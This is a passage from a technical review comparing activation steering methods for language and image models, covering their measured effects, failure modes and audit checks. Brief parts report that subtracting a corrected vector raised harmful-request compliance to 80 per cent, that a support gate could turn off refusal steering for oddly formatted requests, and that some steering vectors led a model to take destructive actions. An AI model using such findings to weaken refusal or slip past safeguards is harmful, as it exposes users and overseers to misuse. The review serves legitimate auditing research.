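That result is weaker than it sounds. Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed when the unwanted token is more likely than the wanted one, even if that was already true without steering. By this measure, random directions reversed 60 to 86 per cent of inputs in most conditions. The sharp part exceeded 86 per cent in only 17 of the 36 conditions. The effect was clearest in Llama, where the sharp part reversed 99 to 100 per cent of inputs for refusal and sycophancy.

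"Reversed" is also a misleading description of the refusal directions. Adding the sharp part made two models refuse 95 to 97 per cent of harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Subtracting it made Llama refuse every harmful request. If both signs produce refusals, these directions probably disrupt the model rather than encode a willingness to comply. Azizi and colleagues also describe them as noise.

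Their correction subtracts the sharp part from the vector. That part holds only 1 to 5 per cent of the vector's squared length, so the corrected vector has a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 with the original. They report that the correction cuts curvature by a factor of 1.7 to 12, with a median of 4. Each factor is the largest eigenvalue divided by the sixteenth largest, which is the ratio of the highest curvature any vector could have before the correction to the highest it could have afterwards. The reduction for the actual CAA vector may be quite different.

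The correction had a large effect on generated text. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests, with ranges across layers:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 36–44% | 88–98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 24–52% | 74–76% |

The CAA vector was supposed to strengthen refusal but weakened it. Flipping its sign helped less than correcting it. In one Qwen layer, the model refused 68 per cent of the time with the flipped vector and 98 per cent with the corrected one. Across refusal, sentiment and sycophancy, the corrected vectors beat the originals in all 25 comparisons.

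Both vectors were applied at the same α, either 3 or 5, which may have been too high for the original. On Llama at α = 3, the KL divergence between steered and unsteered next-token distributions was about 19, which suggests severe disruption, and the correction reduced it by a factor of three to four. Part of the benefit may therefore come from weaker steering. Comparing the vectors at equal off-target KL would test this.

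The correction could also help an attacker. When Azizi and colleagues subtracted the corrected vector to weaken refusal, Qwen complied at least partly with 80 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 68 per cent with the original vector.

Curvature also matters for gradient-based control. In PPLM and Davaripour's experiment, the gradient runs back through the language model's later layers. When those layers amplify a direction, they make it sharper and also enlarge the gradient along it, so these gradients tend to favour sharp directions. A step of η times the gradient lowers the loss if η is small enough, but raises it once η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the curvature. The largest eigenvalues were 50 to 3,727 times the smallest, so a step size that suits a flat direction can be far too large for a sharp one. K-Steering's gradient passes only through its own classifier, so it avoids this bias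 but carries no information about how the later layers will respond.

### Which failures testing can find

Gradient-based control and fixed steering vectors call for different checks. Gradient-based control searches for activations that the classifier scores highly, so it tends to reach regions where the classifier overestimates the attribute. Accuracy on ordinary examples is weak evidence of accuracy in those regions. A fixed vector involves no search while the model runs, and an operator can examine its one direction in advance, but it can't adapt to an input that needs a different adjustment.

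| Failure | Check before deployment | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable classifier gradients | Compare gradients at nearly identical activations | Gradients that are stable but wrong |
| Score rises without the attribute | Have people or a separate classifier rate the steered text | Errors that the raters share with the steering classifier |
| Vector unsuited to the behaviour | Compute SNR and the alignment of pair differences | Individual inputs that respond the wrong way |
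| Anti-steering | Run held-out prompts with and without steering | Failures on unfamiliar kinds of prompt |
| Overreaction in later layers | Measure curvature on a few prompts | Effects at strengths above the one measured |

The curvature check takes under two minutes per layer on one GPU. Comparing behaviour with and without steering is the most direct test for anti-steering. For this test, 500 prompts are enough to estimate a rate of 30 per cent with a standard error of about two points. The comparison can also expose failures of gradient-based control if it measures behaviour independently of the steering classifier.

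An operator who knows the failure rate still can't tell which future inputs will fail. On a multiple-choice question, the operator could run the model with and without steering and check whether m fell, but open-ended text has no single pair of logits to compare. A support gate, which turns steering off for unfamiliar inputs, could prevent some failures on inputs far from the training data. But it would probably miss many anti-steerable inputs, because Braun found them among questions drawn from the same datasets as the training examples.

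## Direct comparisons of adaptive and fixed steering

Several studies compare a fixed direction with an input-dependent method on the same model and task. In image diffusion, a stored direction has beaten freshly computed gradients by a wide margin. In language models, input-dependent methods usually score higher, but much of their advantage comes from adjusting the steering strength or switching steering off.

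### A stored direction in image diffusion

Wang and colleagues wanted to use labelled example images to steer image models toward classes the models had never been conditioned on. Their method, NA-RFM, makes two corrections, both using material prepared in advance.

The first correction acts on the pixels while the image is still very noisy. For each class, the method stores the mean image and the main directions in which the class's images vary. A simple denoiser moves the noisy image toward the class mean, keeping a fraction ν/(ν + σ²) of its displacement from the mean along each direction, where ν is the variance of the class's images in that direction and σ is the noise level. A second denoiser does the same with statistics from all images. The correction is the difference between the two outputs, multiplied by a coefficient λ.

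The correction depends on the current image because both outputs do, so NA-RFM is not purely a fixed vector. The dependence is weak at first, when the correction is close to a constant difference between two mean images. For ν = 9, the fraction is 1 per cent at σ = 30 and rises to 45 per cent at σ = 3.3.

The second correction adds one stored direction to the activations of a single block of the network at middle and low noise. A *Recursive Feature Machine* finds this direction by fitting a smooth classifier to the activations of labelled images and taking the classifier's gradient at every example. It then gives more weight to directions with large gradients and fits the classifier again. After several rounds, the strongest gradient directions form one unit vector, so the stored direction summarizes classifier gradients, much like Davaripour's averaged direction. The sampler multiplies the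 vector by the length of the current activation. It also runs the network with and without the vector and extrapolates from the two predictions, as classifier-free guidance does.

The main test used CIFAR-10, with a separate classifier judging whether each picture showed the target class:

| Method | Target accuracy | FID | Recall | Time for 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-free gradient guidance | 77.1% | 73.9 | 0.36 | 101.7 s |
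| Noise-trained classifier | 86.0% | 41.9 | 0.43 | 6.9 s |
| Pixel correction only, λ = 3 | 62% | 99 | – | 5.8 s |
| Pixel correction only, λ = 8 | 80% | 120 | – | 5.8 s |
| Stored direction only | 94.8% | 40.3 | – | 6.8 s |
| Both corrections (NA-RFM) | 96.6% | 41.4 | 0.44 | 6.2 s |

Most of the accuracy gain comes from the fixed part. On its own, the stored direction is almost nine points more accurate than the noise-trained classifier, with a slightly better FID, and the sample-dependent correction adds less than two points. NA-RFM's accuracy was nearly the same when measured with two other classifiers. The method is 16 times faster than training-free guidance but only about 10 per cent faster than the noise-trained classifier. On ImageNet, preparing four classes took 25 minutes, and the faster sampling saved that much time after 22 images.

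The methods used different information. Training-free guidance relies on an existing classifier of clean images, while NA-RFM learned its directions from 1,000 labelled images per class and took its pixel statistics from the training set. Guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images is a fairer comparison, but it used a sampler that adds fresh noise, whereas NA-RFM used a deterministic one.

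NA-RFM was also more accurate than training-free guidance on four ImageNet classes, at 75.8 per cent against 59.8. For one of them, tandem bicycles, Wang and colleagues set λ to zero, so the 97.7 per cent accuracy came from the stored direction alone. On four bird species, most of them absent from the model's training classes, NA-RFM's accuracy was only 14.1 per cent, against 2.2 for training-free guidance. On faces, NA-RFM was more accurate but produced worse images. For combinations of gender and age, its accuracy was 96.0 per cent against 75.2, but its log-KID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better), was −2.0 against −3.9.

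Accuracy depended heavily on where and when steering was applied. On CIFAR-10, steering at the last encoder block gave 97.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 47.4 per cent at the network's narrowest point. With the stored direction alone, steering the second half of the sampling steps gave 90.2 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for the first half. Steering twenty late steps instead of ten raised accuracy from 35.2 to 60.8 per cent. A single direction may be enough partly because the network can respond to each intervention before the next, whereas an ordinary language model makes only one pass per token.

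Wang and colleagues also tried the mean difference on one class, a white dog breed called the kuvasz. It reached 6.2 per cent accuracy and produced many dogs standing in similar profile, while the learned direction reached 30.5 per cent with more varied poses. In language models, the mean difference has usually been the better choice. The kuvasz result covers only one class, but it suggests that this preference may not carry over to images.

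### Guidance and steering in the same sampler

The two techniques can also work together. Stable Diffusion 1.5 follows text prompts but offers no direct control over depth of field, meaning how sharply the subject stands out from a blurred background. Wang and colleagues learned a direction for shallow depth of field from about 600 photographs of each kind and combined three predictions:

ε = ε_u + 7.5 (ε_c − ε_u) + 4 (ε_s − ε_c)

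Here ε_u is the unconditional prediction, ε_c the prediction with the prompt, and ε_s the prediction with both the prompt and the steering vector. The first difference is ordinary classifier-free guidance, and the second amplifies the effect of the vector. Over 100 images, background sharpness fell by 27.6 per cent, and the ratio of foreground to background sharpness rose from 2.25 to 2.58.

Masked diffusion language models permit the same combination, with logits in place of noise predictions. They revisit the text over many steps, so an experimenter can time guidance and steering separately. Rojas and colleagues found that strong guidance harms these models early and helps later, and the CIFAR-10 steering results also favour later steps, though perhaps for different reasons. The image model's activations on noised training images carried almost no class information at high noise, so there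 was little to learn a direction from. A text model with most of its tokens masked could still read the user's whole prompt, so an early direction might work well.

### K-Steering against the mean difference

In language models, the simplest comparison sets K-Steering's classifier gradient against CAA's fixed mean difference. Oozeer and colleagues measured how much each method raised the probability of the wanted behaviours according to a classifier on the model's final layer. Averaged over their five pairings of model and dataset, the rise for a single behaviour was 0.42 with K-Steering and 0.18 with CAA. For two behaviours at once it was 0.19 against 0.14, and for three, 0.08 against 0.04. The advantage was largest for one behaviour, although the method was designed for combinations. K-Steering led CAA in 14 of the 15 individual comparisons. (The paper's text has it ahead in all of them,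 but its table shows CAA leading for pairs of tones on Mistral.)

This measure favours K-Steering, because the final-layer classifier has the same architecture and training procedure as the one that supplies the gradients. Oozeer and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o mini to rate the text in the combinations where the classifier's scores differed most between the methods. K-Steering received the higher rating in 10 of 15 cases, and averaged 0.30 out of 1 against 0.26 for the other method. If each method were equally likely to rate higher in each case, K-Steering would still win at least 10 of the 15 about 15 per cent of the time.

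The difference disappeared when both methods steered every layer. Over six pairs of debating styles, one to adopt and one to avoid, K-Steering averaged 0.75 and CAA 0.78. K-Steering scored 0.73 when it took several gradient steps at a single layer, with a narrower range of step sizes. For removing a behaviour, K-Steering beat ablating a fixed direction on six of ten debating styles but on none of the six conversational tones. On the "expert" tone, K-Steering scored 0.43 and ablation scored 0.70.

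K-Steering seemed to preserve general ability better than CAA. On 171 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, CAA lowered the Llama model's accuracy from 57.3 per cent to between 52.8 and 55.5, while K-Steering left it unchanged. A difference in steering strength may explain part of this. K-Steering pushes each activation less when the text is long, and these test prompts included three worked examples, so its vectors may have been much weaker there than on the short questions used to calibrate them.

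### COBRAS: adapting the direction, the strength and the decision to steer

Dalili and colleagues built a method, COBRAS, whose parts can be tested separately. It scales each activation to unit length, moves it over the surface of the resulting sphere and then restores its original length. At an activation x the direction of movement is

v(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ⁺ · (arc from x to wanted example i) − Σⱼ wⱼ⁻ · (arc from x to unwanted example j)

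The weights depend on how close each example is to x. They also depend on a *Schrödinger bridge*, the plan that carries the cloud of unwanted activations onto the wanted one while departing as little as possible from random motion. COBRAS takes ten steps and recomputes the direction each time. Every step has the length

Δ = (T/10) · s · g · θ

where T is the overall strength and θ is the initial angle between the activation and the mean difference. The coefficient s lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the activation lines up with the mean difference, so text that already shows the behaviour gets a smaller push.

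The last factor, g, is a *support gate*, which weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples. It compares the prompt's final activation with those of familiar reference prompts. If r is the share of reference prompts that are more familiar than this one, then

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.8, a prompt less familiar than 90 per cent of the references gets half the usual steering, and one less familiar than all of them gets none. COBRAS computes g once per prompt and uses it for the whole answer.

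The main tests left the gate off. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, these were the percentages of answers that a judge model rated both truthful and informative:

| Model | Unsteered | CAA | Best other rival | COBRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 63.5 | 68.1 |
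| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 | 69.7 |

Scores varied by up to about two points between runs, so only the lead on Llama is clear. For helpfulness, a reward model scored COBRAS's answers above the unsteered ones 52 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for CAA. COBRAS produced less toxic text than CAA in three of the four models. In the fourth, Falcon, CAA cut toxicity further but raised perplexity fivefold.

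### How much comes from the gate

The methods look very different on tasks they weren't built for. Dalili and colleagues gave four methods the same simplified gate, which measures only the distance from a prompt to the unwanted examples. They fitted every method on TruthfulQA, then also tested Llama on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Without steering, the model scored 43.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, 48.7 on GSM8K and 61.6 on MMLU. These are the steered scores, in per cent, without the gate and with it:

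| Method | TruthfulQA, no gate | TruthfulQA, gate | GSM8K, no gate | GSM8K, gate | MMLU, no gate | MMLU, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0 | 58.6 | 15.8 | 48.9 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 58.2 | 20.4 | 49.5 | 60.4 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 61.7 | 1.0 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 63.6 | 1.3 | 47.7 | 48.5 | 61.6 |

Without a gate, COBRAS did more damage than the fixed vector on unfamiliar prompts, despite its adaptive direction, and the model lost nearly all its ability to solve arithmetic problems. With a gate, every method, including CAA, returned to roughly the unsteered scores. The gate therefore preserves the model's other abilities, and an operator can add one to a fixed vector, though this lowers the TruthfulQA score by 2.4 points.

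Results on the target task differ, but the adaptive direction contributes little there too. Gated COBRAS gains 20.6 points over the unsteered model, and gated CAA gains 15.6. SphericalSteer turns each activation toward the mean difference by an amount that depends on the activation, so it adapts the strength but keeps a fixed destination. It gains 3.1 points more than CAA, and COBRAS gains another 1.9. ODESteer, whose direction changes at every step, scores slightly below CAA when both are gated. The four methods also differ in other ways, so this breakdown is approximate.

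Dalili and colleagues' ablations support the same conclusion. When they gave every example equal weight, the TruthfulQA score fell only from 63.6 to 62.9. If all the examples lie at similar angles from x, the equally weighted direction is just the mean difference with its component along x removed. Even the full version doesn't adapt much, because it sets the width of its similarity function by the farthest example. The function then ranges only from 0.61 to 1, so nearby examples get little more weight than distant ones.

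Removing the coefficient s did far more harm, dropping the score to 34.3, below that of the unsteered model, as the answers became more truthful but much less informative. Part of the drop came from stronger steering overall. After Dalili and colleagues reduced T to restore the average step length, the score recovered to 50.4. Much of COBRAS's benefit therefore comes from steering activations more strongly the further they are from the wanted behaviour.

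The gate has its own limits. MMLU and GSM8K prompts contained worked examples in a different format from TruthfulQA's, which makes them easy to recognise as unfamiliar. On Llama, the full support gate reduced steering to less than a tenth of its usual strength on both. On Natural Questions, which uses the same instruction as TruthfulQA, it only halved the steering strength. With a looser setting of p = 0.9, accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 67.1 to 60.3 per cent. The simplified gate can also be sensitive to its settings. Raising its reference quantile from 0.98 to 0.995 cut GSM8K accuracy from 47.5 to 11.6 per cent.

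A gate protects the model's other abilities by not steering the model on unfamiliar prompts, but attacks on safety measures often look unfamiliar. If an operator used a gated vector to strengthen refusal, an oddly formatted request might turn the steering off. Tests of factual questions and arithmetic can't reveal this failure.

### Learned activation flows

A third design trains a network to move the activations. The operator describes the wanted behaviour in words, and the network supplies a velocity for each activation, so it needs neither a separate vector nor a separate classifier for each behaviour. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, call their version FLAS. They trained it on 16,000 described concepts, with the language model's weights frozen, to make the model more likely to write example answers that show the concept. At run time, the activation takes three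 steps,

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/3) · v(hₖ, t, c)

where c is the description, t is the time along the path and T sets the strength.

FLAS was tested on AxBench, which has the advantage of having been designed by other researchers. AxBench rates each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently, then takes the harmonic mean. An answer rated 0 on any of these scores 0 overall, so a method can't score well by giving up fluency.

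| Method | Gemma-2-2B, training concepts | Gemma-2-2B, new concepts | Gemma-2-9B, training concepts | Gemma-2-9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

The mean difference does very badly here, and far worse than in the tests by Oozeer and colleagues or Dalili and colleagues. AxBench covers many concepts, often narrow ones, while those tests covered broad traits such as truthfulness and tone. HyperSteer, which also reads a description but produces a single displacement, closes about two-thirds of the gap between the mean difference and FLAS on the smaller model's training concepts. This suggests training on many examples matters more than following a curved path. Jin and colleagues also trained a one-step version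 of FLAS, which scored 0.837 on new concepts, compared with 1.015 for three steps and 1.020 for ten.

FLAS works across a wide range of strengths. Training used random values of T from 0.5 to 2, and instruction-following and fluency stayed high up to T = 4. However, FLAS requires training and inspecting a larger component, which has 98 million weights for the 2-billion-weight model.

*UniSteer* uses a flow differently. Its network learns to turn random noise into activations that match a description. To steer, it runs the flow part of the way backward under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under the wanted one. Its tests compare one shared network with methods fitted separately to each behaviour. These are the results on Qwen2.5-7B:

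| Method | Persona traits (0 to 100) | TruthfulQA | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.1 | 85.9 | 0.00 |
| CAA | 80.7 | 81.5 | 0.11 |
| ODESteer | 11.7 | 87.7 | 0.08 |
| LoReFT (learned edit) | 42.8 | 84.0 | 0.60 |
| UniSteer | 81.8 | 90.8 | 0.68 |

The ranking of fixed and adaptive steering changes with the task. CAA almost matches UniSteer at inducing traits such as sycophancy, but it makes answers to TruthfulQA worse. ODESteer improves those answers but falls well short of UniSteer at inducing traits. The trait scores exclude answers rated 40 or below for coherence, so they don't show how often each method produced incoherent text.

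UniSteer's lead is also less consistent on smaller models. LoReFT beat UniSteer on AxBench with a 1-billion-weight Llama model, and on TruthfulQA with both that model and a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. When prompts set five formal constraints, such as including a given phrase, UniSteer left Qwen2.5-7B's success rate unchanged at 21.5 per cent. With ten constraints, it raised the rate from 10.4 to 13.1 per cent.

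### Dose, tuning and model size

The researchers did not match the methods by off-target KL in any of these main comparisons, so a higher score may simply reflect stronger steering. Oozeer and colleagues came closest to a fair rule by giving each method the largest strength that kept the text coherent. COBRAS's scores are harder to interpret because Dalili and colleagues swept its strength from 0.1 to 1 and chose a value for each model, but tested its rivals only at 1 and at their published strengths. For Llama, the published strengths were 4 to 6. Nothing between 1 and 4 was tested, so a fixed vector that works best at 2 or 3 would have looked worse than it is.

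Tuning settings separately for each target raises the same concern in image diffusion. For the four ImageNet classes, Wang and colleagues used different values of λ, different ranges of noise levels, and amplification factors from 4 to 12. An operator with a new target would have to search for these settings again, and the reported preparation time doesn't include that search.

All the language models in these comparisons had between 1 and 9 billion weights, and the adaptive methods' advantage was often smaller when the unsteered model already performed well. COBRAS beat CAA on TruthfulQA by 7.1 points on Llama, which scored 43 per cent without steering, but by only 2.0 on Qwen, which scored 65. FLAS's lead over prompting on new concepts fell from 0.253 on the 2-billion-weight Gemma model to 0.022 on the 9-billion-weight model. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but these results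 give little reason to expect a large advantage over prompting in the much bigger models that companies deploy.

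## What an auditor can check in each design

When two steering methods push with different strengths, their scores don't show which one has the better direction. That is only one of the difficulties facing an auditor, someone who has to judge a steered model without having built it. The auditor has four separate questions to answer:

- What did the operator do to the model?
- Can someone else replay it exactly?
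- Does the effect come from the concept on the label, such as honesty?
- What else changed?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, an operator could publish an "honesty" vector with full instructions for using it, and the vector might still work by making the model contradict whoever it talks to.

### The records each design needs

| | Fixed vector | Gradient-based control |
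|---|---|---|
| Direction | The vector | Classifier weights, objective, and the actual change to each token's activation |
| Strength | α | Step size, decay rate, number of steps, penalties |
| Place | Layers and token positions | Layers and token positions |
| Conditions | Any gate or random choice that turns steering on or off | The same |
| Origin | Source prompts, and the token position that supplied the activations | Training texts, labels and token positions |

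Both designs also need the exact model version, the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed.

The record should include a steering vector's origin because vectors with the same label can be very different. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) kept the steering procedure fixed on three models and changed only the activations used to compute the signal. The targets included mentioning a given object, writing with many emoji and refusing requests. Averaging activations over answers that already showed the behaviour gave a success rate of 19.8 per cent. Reading the activation at the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, just before the model began to answer, gave 47.6 per cent. Reading it at the last token of a prompt plus an answer, which is close to the CAA recipe, gave 24.8 per cent. Each figure is for the best layers and strengths found in a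 search.

An auditor has to store much more for K-Steering than for a steering vector. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a vector is 4,096 numbers. K-Steering's classifier for the same model would have about 1.1 million weights, and logging its changes to the activations over a 1,000-token answer would add about 4 million numbers per layer. An auditor could in principle recompute those changes from the classifier, but small numerical differences between machines can move an activation into a region where the classifier has a different gradient, so a log of the actual changes is safer.

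An auditor can examine a vector's single direction in advance, but can only sample a classifier's directions on test prompts. The auditor can't tell what a vector is for from its 4,096 numbers, but can use a log of the classifier's objective to check whether the procedure did what its designers built it to do. Neither the numbers nor the log can be used to determine whether the text became more honest.

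### Giving every direction the same dose

*STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) presents an audit that tests whether a steering vector's effect comes from the concept it is named after. The paper mainly audits a CAA vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. On 128 forced-choice questions, the vector raised the logit of the wanted answer relative to the other by an average of 4.23.

To interpret that number, an auditor has to know what effect other vectors would have had. Researchers usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length, but vectors of equal length can change a model's output by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues therefore matched directions by off-target KL. For each unit direction v, they searched for a coefficient c that put the divergence of the unsteered distribution from the steered one between 0.09 and 0.11, averaged over neutral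 prompts and a window of 16 tokens. The search never used the sycophancy questions, so it couldn't favour one direction on that test.

For small pushes, the divergence κ is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's output distribution reacts to a small push in each direction. A push of size c changes a behaviour score s by about c · vᵀ∇s. Solving the first formula for c and substituting gives

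Δs ≈ √(2κ) · vᵀ∇s / √(vᵀFv)

When κ is fixed, directions differ only in how much they change the behaviour per unit of general disturbance. Suppose vᵀFv is 0.02 for one direction and 2 for another. At c = 1, their divergences are 0.01 and 1, a hundredfold difference. Bringing both to 0.1 requires c = 3.2 for the first and c = 0.32 for the second.

The match holds only for the chosen neutral prompts and number of tokens. An auditor also cannot use the formula to predict the effect of a much larger dose.

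### Why random directions are a weak control

Luo and colleagues compared the CAA vector with 320 directions from each of three families:

- *Isotropic* directions are completely random.
- *Principal-component* directions are random mixtures of the eight directions in which activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomised* directions use the same pairs of examples as the CAA vector. A coin flip decides, for each pair, whether to reverse the difference between wanted and unwanted activations before averaging.

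Because they had saved the random seed, they could later rebuild all 960 directions, measure each one's cosine with the CAA vector, and compare it with the effect already recorded for that direction.

| Family | Standard deviation of cosine with CAA | 95th percentile of effects | Directions that beat CAA | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
| Principal-component | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 |
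| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 |

The vector had to reach a p-value below 0.01, so it passed against the first two families and failed against the third.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The isotropic test is therefore weak, since it shows only that the CAA vector has a larger effect than directions almost unrelated to it. Directions with a cosine of about 0.30 to the CAA vector (about 73 degrees away) produced 73 per cent of its effect on average, well above the isotropic 95th percentile. Directions at a cosine of 0.49 produced 85 per cent, and those at 0.90 produced 97 per cent. Even the isotropic directions raised the score by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the CAA effect, so a good part of the apparent reduction in sycophancy comes simply from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

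Those percentages exaggerate the role of the cosine because they pool the three families. Nearly all directions with a cosine near zero are isotropic, and those with high cosines come from the other two families. If all 320 isotropic directions fall in the near-zero group of 374, as their narrow spread implies, the other 54 averaged an effect of about 1.9. Some of the rise from zero to 0.30 therefore reflects the change of family. Effect and cosine still had a rank correlation of 0.94 within the sign-randomised family.

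The sign-randomised control has the opposite weakness, because many of its directions are close to the CAA vector. A quarter had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the CAA vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. To predict this overlap, Luo and colleagues write dᵢ for the difference within pair i and u for the unit vector along the average difference:

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖)

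A approximates the standard deviation of the cosines. Here A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. Using more pairs doesn't reduce the overlap, because random signs shrink the part along u and the whole vector by the same factor.

Reversing signs at random can make a perfectly consistent concept fail the control. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the reversals would always give that vector's direction or its opposite, so after matching by KL, about half of the comparison directions would tie with the original. Vectors from consistent pairs also steered most reliably in Braun's tests, so the control is hardest to pass for the best candidates. Reversing exactly half of the pairs would avoid the problem in this case, because whatever the pairs share would cancel.

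Luo and colleagues stress that the overlap doesn't invalidate the p-value, which depends on the assumption that without the concept, either order within a pair would be equally likely. But the overlap does limit what an auditor can conclude from a failure.

### What the sycophancy vector passed and failed

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| The average effect beats all three families | Failed against sign-randomised directions |
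| The worst-affected questions do better than under comparison directions | Failed against all three families |
| Reversing the vector reverses the effect | Passed (−3.90) |
| A vector from new data shifts the answer score | Passed in Qwen, failed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Gemma-3-27B |
| It also makes more answers correct | Failed in all three models |
| The score improves when the user is wrong and holds up when the user is right | Passed in one of four tests |
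| People find more correct facts in free text when the user is wrong | Passed in DeepSeek, failed in Qwen |

The test of the worst-affected questions used the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects. For the CAA vector this was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved the wrong way. Averages hide this anti-steering. About 97 per cent of the isotropic directions did at least as well. But nobody has established how large an advantage the test could detect, so the vector's failure isn't evidence that it has no specific effect.

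Luo and colleagues checked that a vector can pass the combined test of average and worst-affected questions. In a later experiment, they used 512 questions and 999 comparison directions per family, and reversed exactly half of the pairs in each block of 16. Vectors that switch from English to French passed in both Qwen and DeepSeek, while a detoxification vector passed in DeepSeek but failed in Qwen. None of the three passes held up in a sensitivity analysis that allowed a slight departure from the random-sign assumption.

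To calibrate the test of the average effect, they also built directions with a known cosine to the gradient of the behaviour score. An otherwise random direction with a cosine of only 0.20 produced an effect of 4.27, slightly more than the CAA vector, whose cosine was 0.15.

Luo and colleagues' most revealing test paired each of 64 facts with a user who was wrong about it and a user who was right. They scored two models in two ways, giving four cases. In all four, steering raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a paper about an anti-sycophancy vector would normally report. In three, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector made the model oppose the user. In the fourth case, the number of facts on which Qwen chose the correct answer when the user was wrong still fell from 51 to 50, even though the score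 rose.

The models ranked differently on free text. When users were mistaken, the share of answers with the correct fact rose by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek and by less than 2 in Qwen, although Qwen had done better on the answer scores. A 64-token limit cut off nearly all the answers, so neither result is much evidence about longer conversations.

Three people rated 1,368 of these answers and agreed on the truthfulness of every one. The automatic judge, Gemma-3-27B, had a macro-F1 (an average over categories of a measure that combines precision and recall) of only 0.56, and it scored zero in at least one of the main categories. The plan required 0.80, so Luo and colleagues treated the judge's 246,528 labels as exploratory. Many other steering experiments also use model judges for their scores, and a judge that recognises fluent text may still be unreliable at judging truth.

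An auditor could rebuild this vector exactly and still not know whether "anti-sycophancy" is the right name for it. The detailed comparison of effect and cosine covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model, and Luo and colleagues planned it after seeing the main results, so we don't know how often other vectors have the same problem.

### Side effects on refusal

A correctly labelled steering vector can still change behaviour it wasn't meant to affect. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using vectors for traits that have no obvious connection to refusal. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. Some vectors made the models much more compliant, and others made them refuse more. A vector that strengthened refusal also led Qwen models to refuse harmless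 requests.

The cosine between a trait's steering vector and the model's *refusal direction* was a better guide to the trait's effect than the trait's meaning, which was a poor one. The refusal direction is the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless requests. In five of the six models, this cosine explained at least 85 per cent of the variation in one set of tests, but in the smallest model it explained almost nothing. An auditor can compute the cosine without generating any text.

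A low cosine doesn't guarantee safety. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector along the refusal direction, the side effect usually shrank by only 15 to 25 per cent. They suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The cosine is useful as a warning sign, but an auditor also has to test refusal directly, with harmful and harmless requests. These tests matter more because a vector can induce misalignment well outside the area it was derived from, as Cao and colleagues found with insecure code.

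Steering can also have counterintuitive side effects. Failure First's analysis of the Claude Mythos Preview system card describes tests in which vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often. Vectors for negative emotions had the opposite effect.

### Spillover from one value to another

Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tested whether steering toward one value affected others that an operator might want to adjust separately. They steered answers about climate toward accuracy, economics, social justice or duties to future generations. A judge model then compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose the one that emphasized a given value more. Their *net steering effect* is the steered answer's win rate on the target value minus its average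 win rate on the other three.

They attribute spillover to overlap between the directions, which they measure with the *Gram matrix* G. When the directions are unit vectors, each entry Gᵢⱼ = dᵢ·dⱼ is the cosine of the angle between dᵢ and dⱼ. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions they built from contrasting prompts had cosines between 0.70 and 0.85. An auditor can compute the whole matrix before deployment.

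The operator can also use the matrix to correct the push. If w lists the wanted change along each direction, the corrected coefficients are G⁻¹w. For example, if two directions have a cosine of 0.7, using (1, 0) as the coefficients also moves the activation by 0.7 along the second direction. The corrected coefficients, (1.96, −1.37), move it by 1 along the first and 0 along the second. The corrected push is 40 per cent longer unless the operator rescales it.

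| Llama-3.2-3B | Target win rate | Average win rate on other values | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

The correction more than doubled the net effect, but there was no measurable leak for it to remove. A win rate of 50 per cent means no change, so the uncorrected vectors left the other values about where they were on average, despite the large overlaps. After the correction, answers emphasised the other values less than unsteered answers did. An operator may want that reduction, but it is also a side effect. Because it counts as a success in the net figure, an auditor should ask for both win rates.

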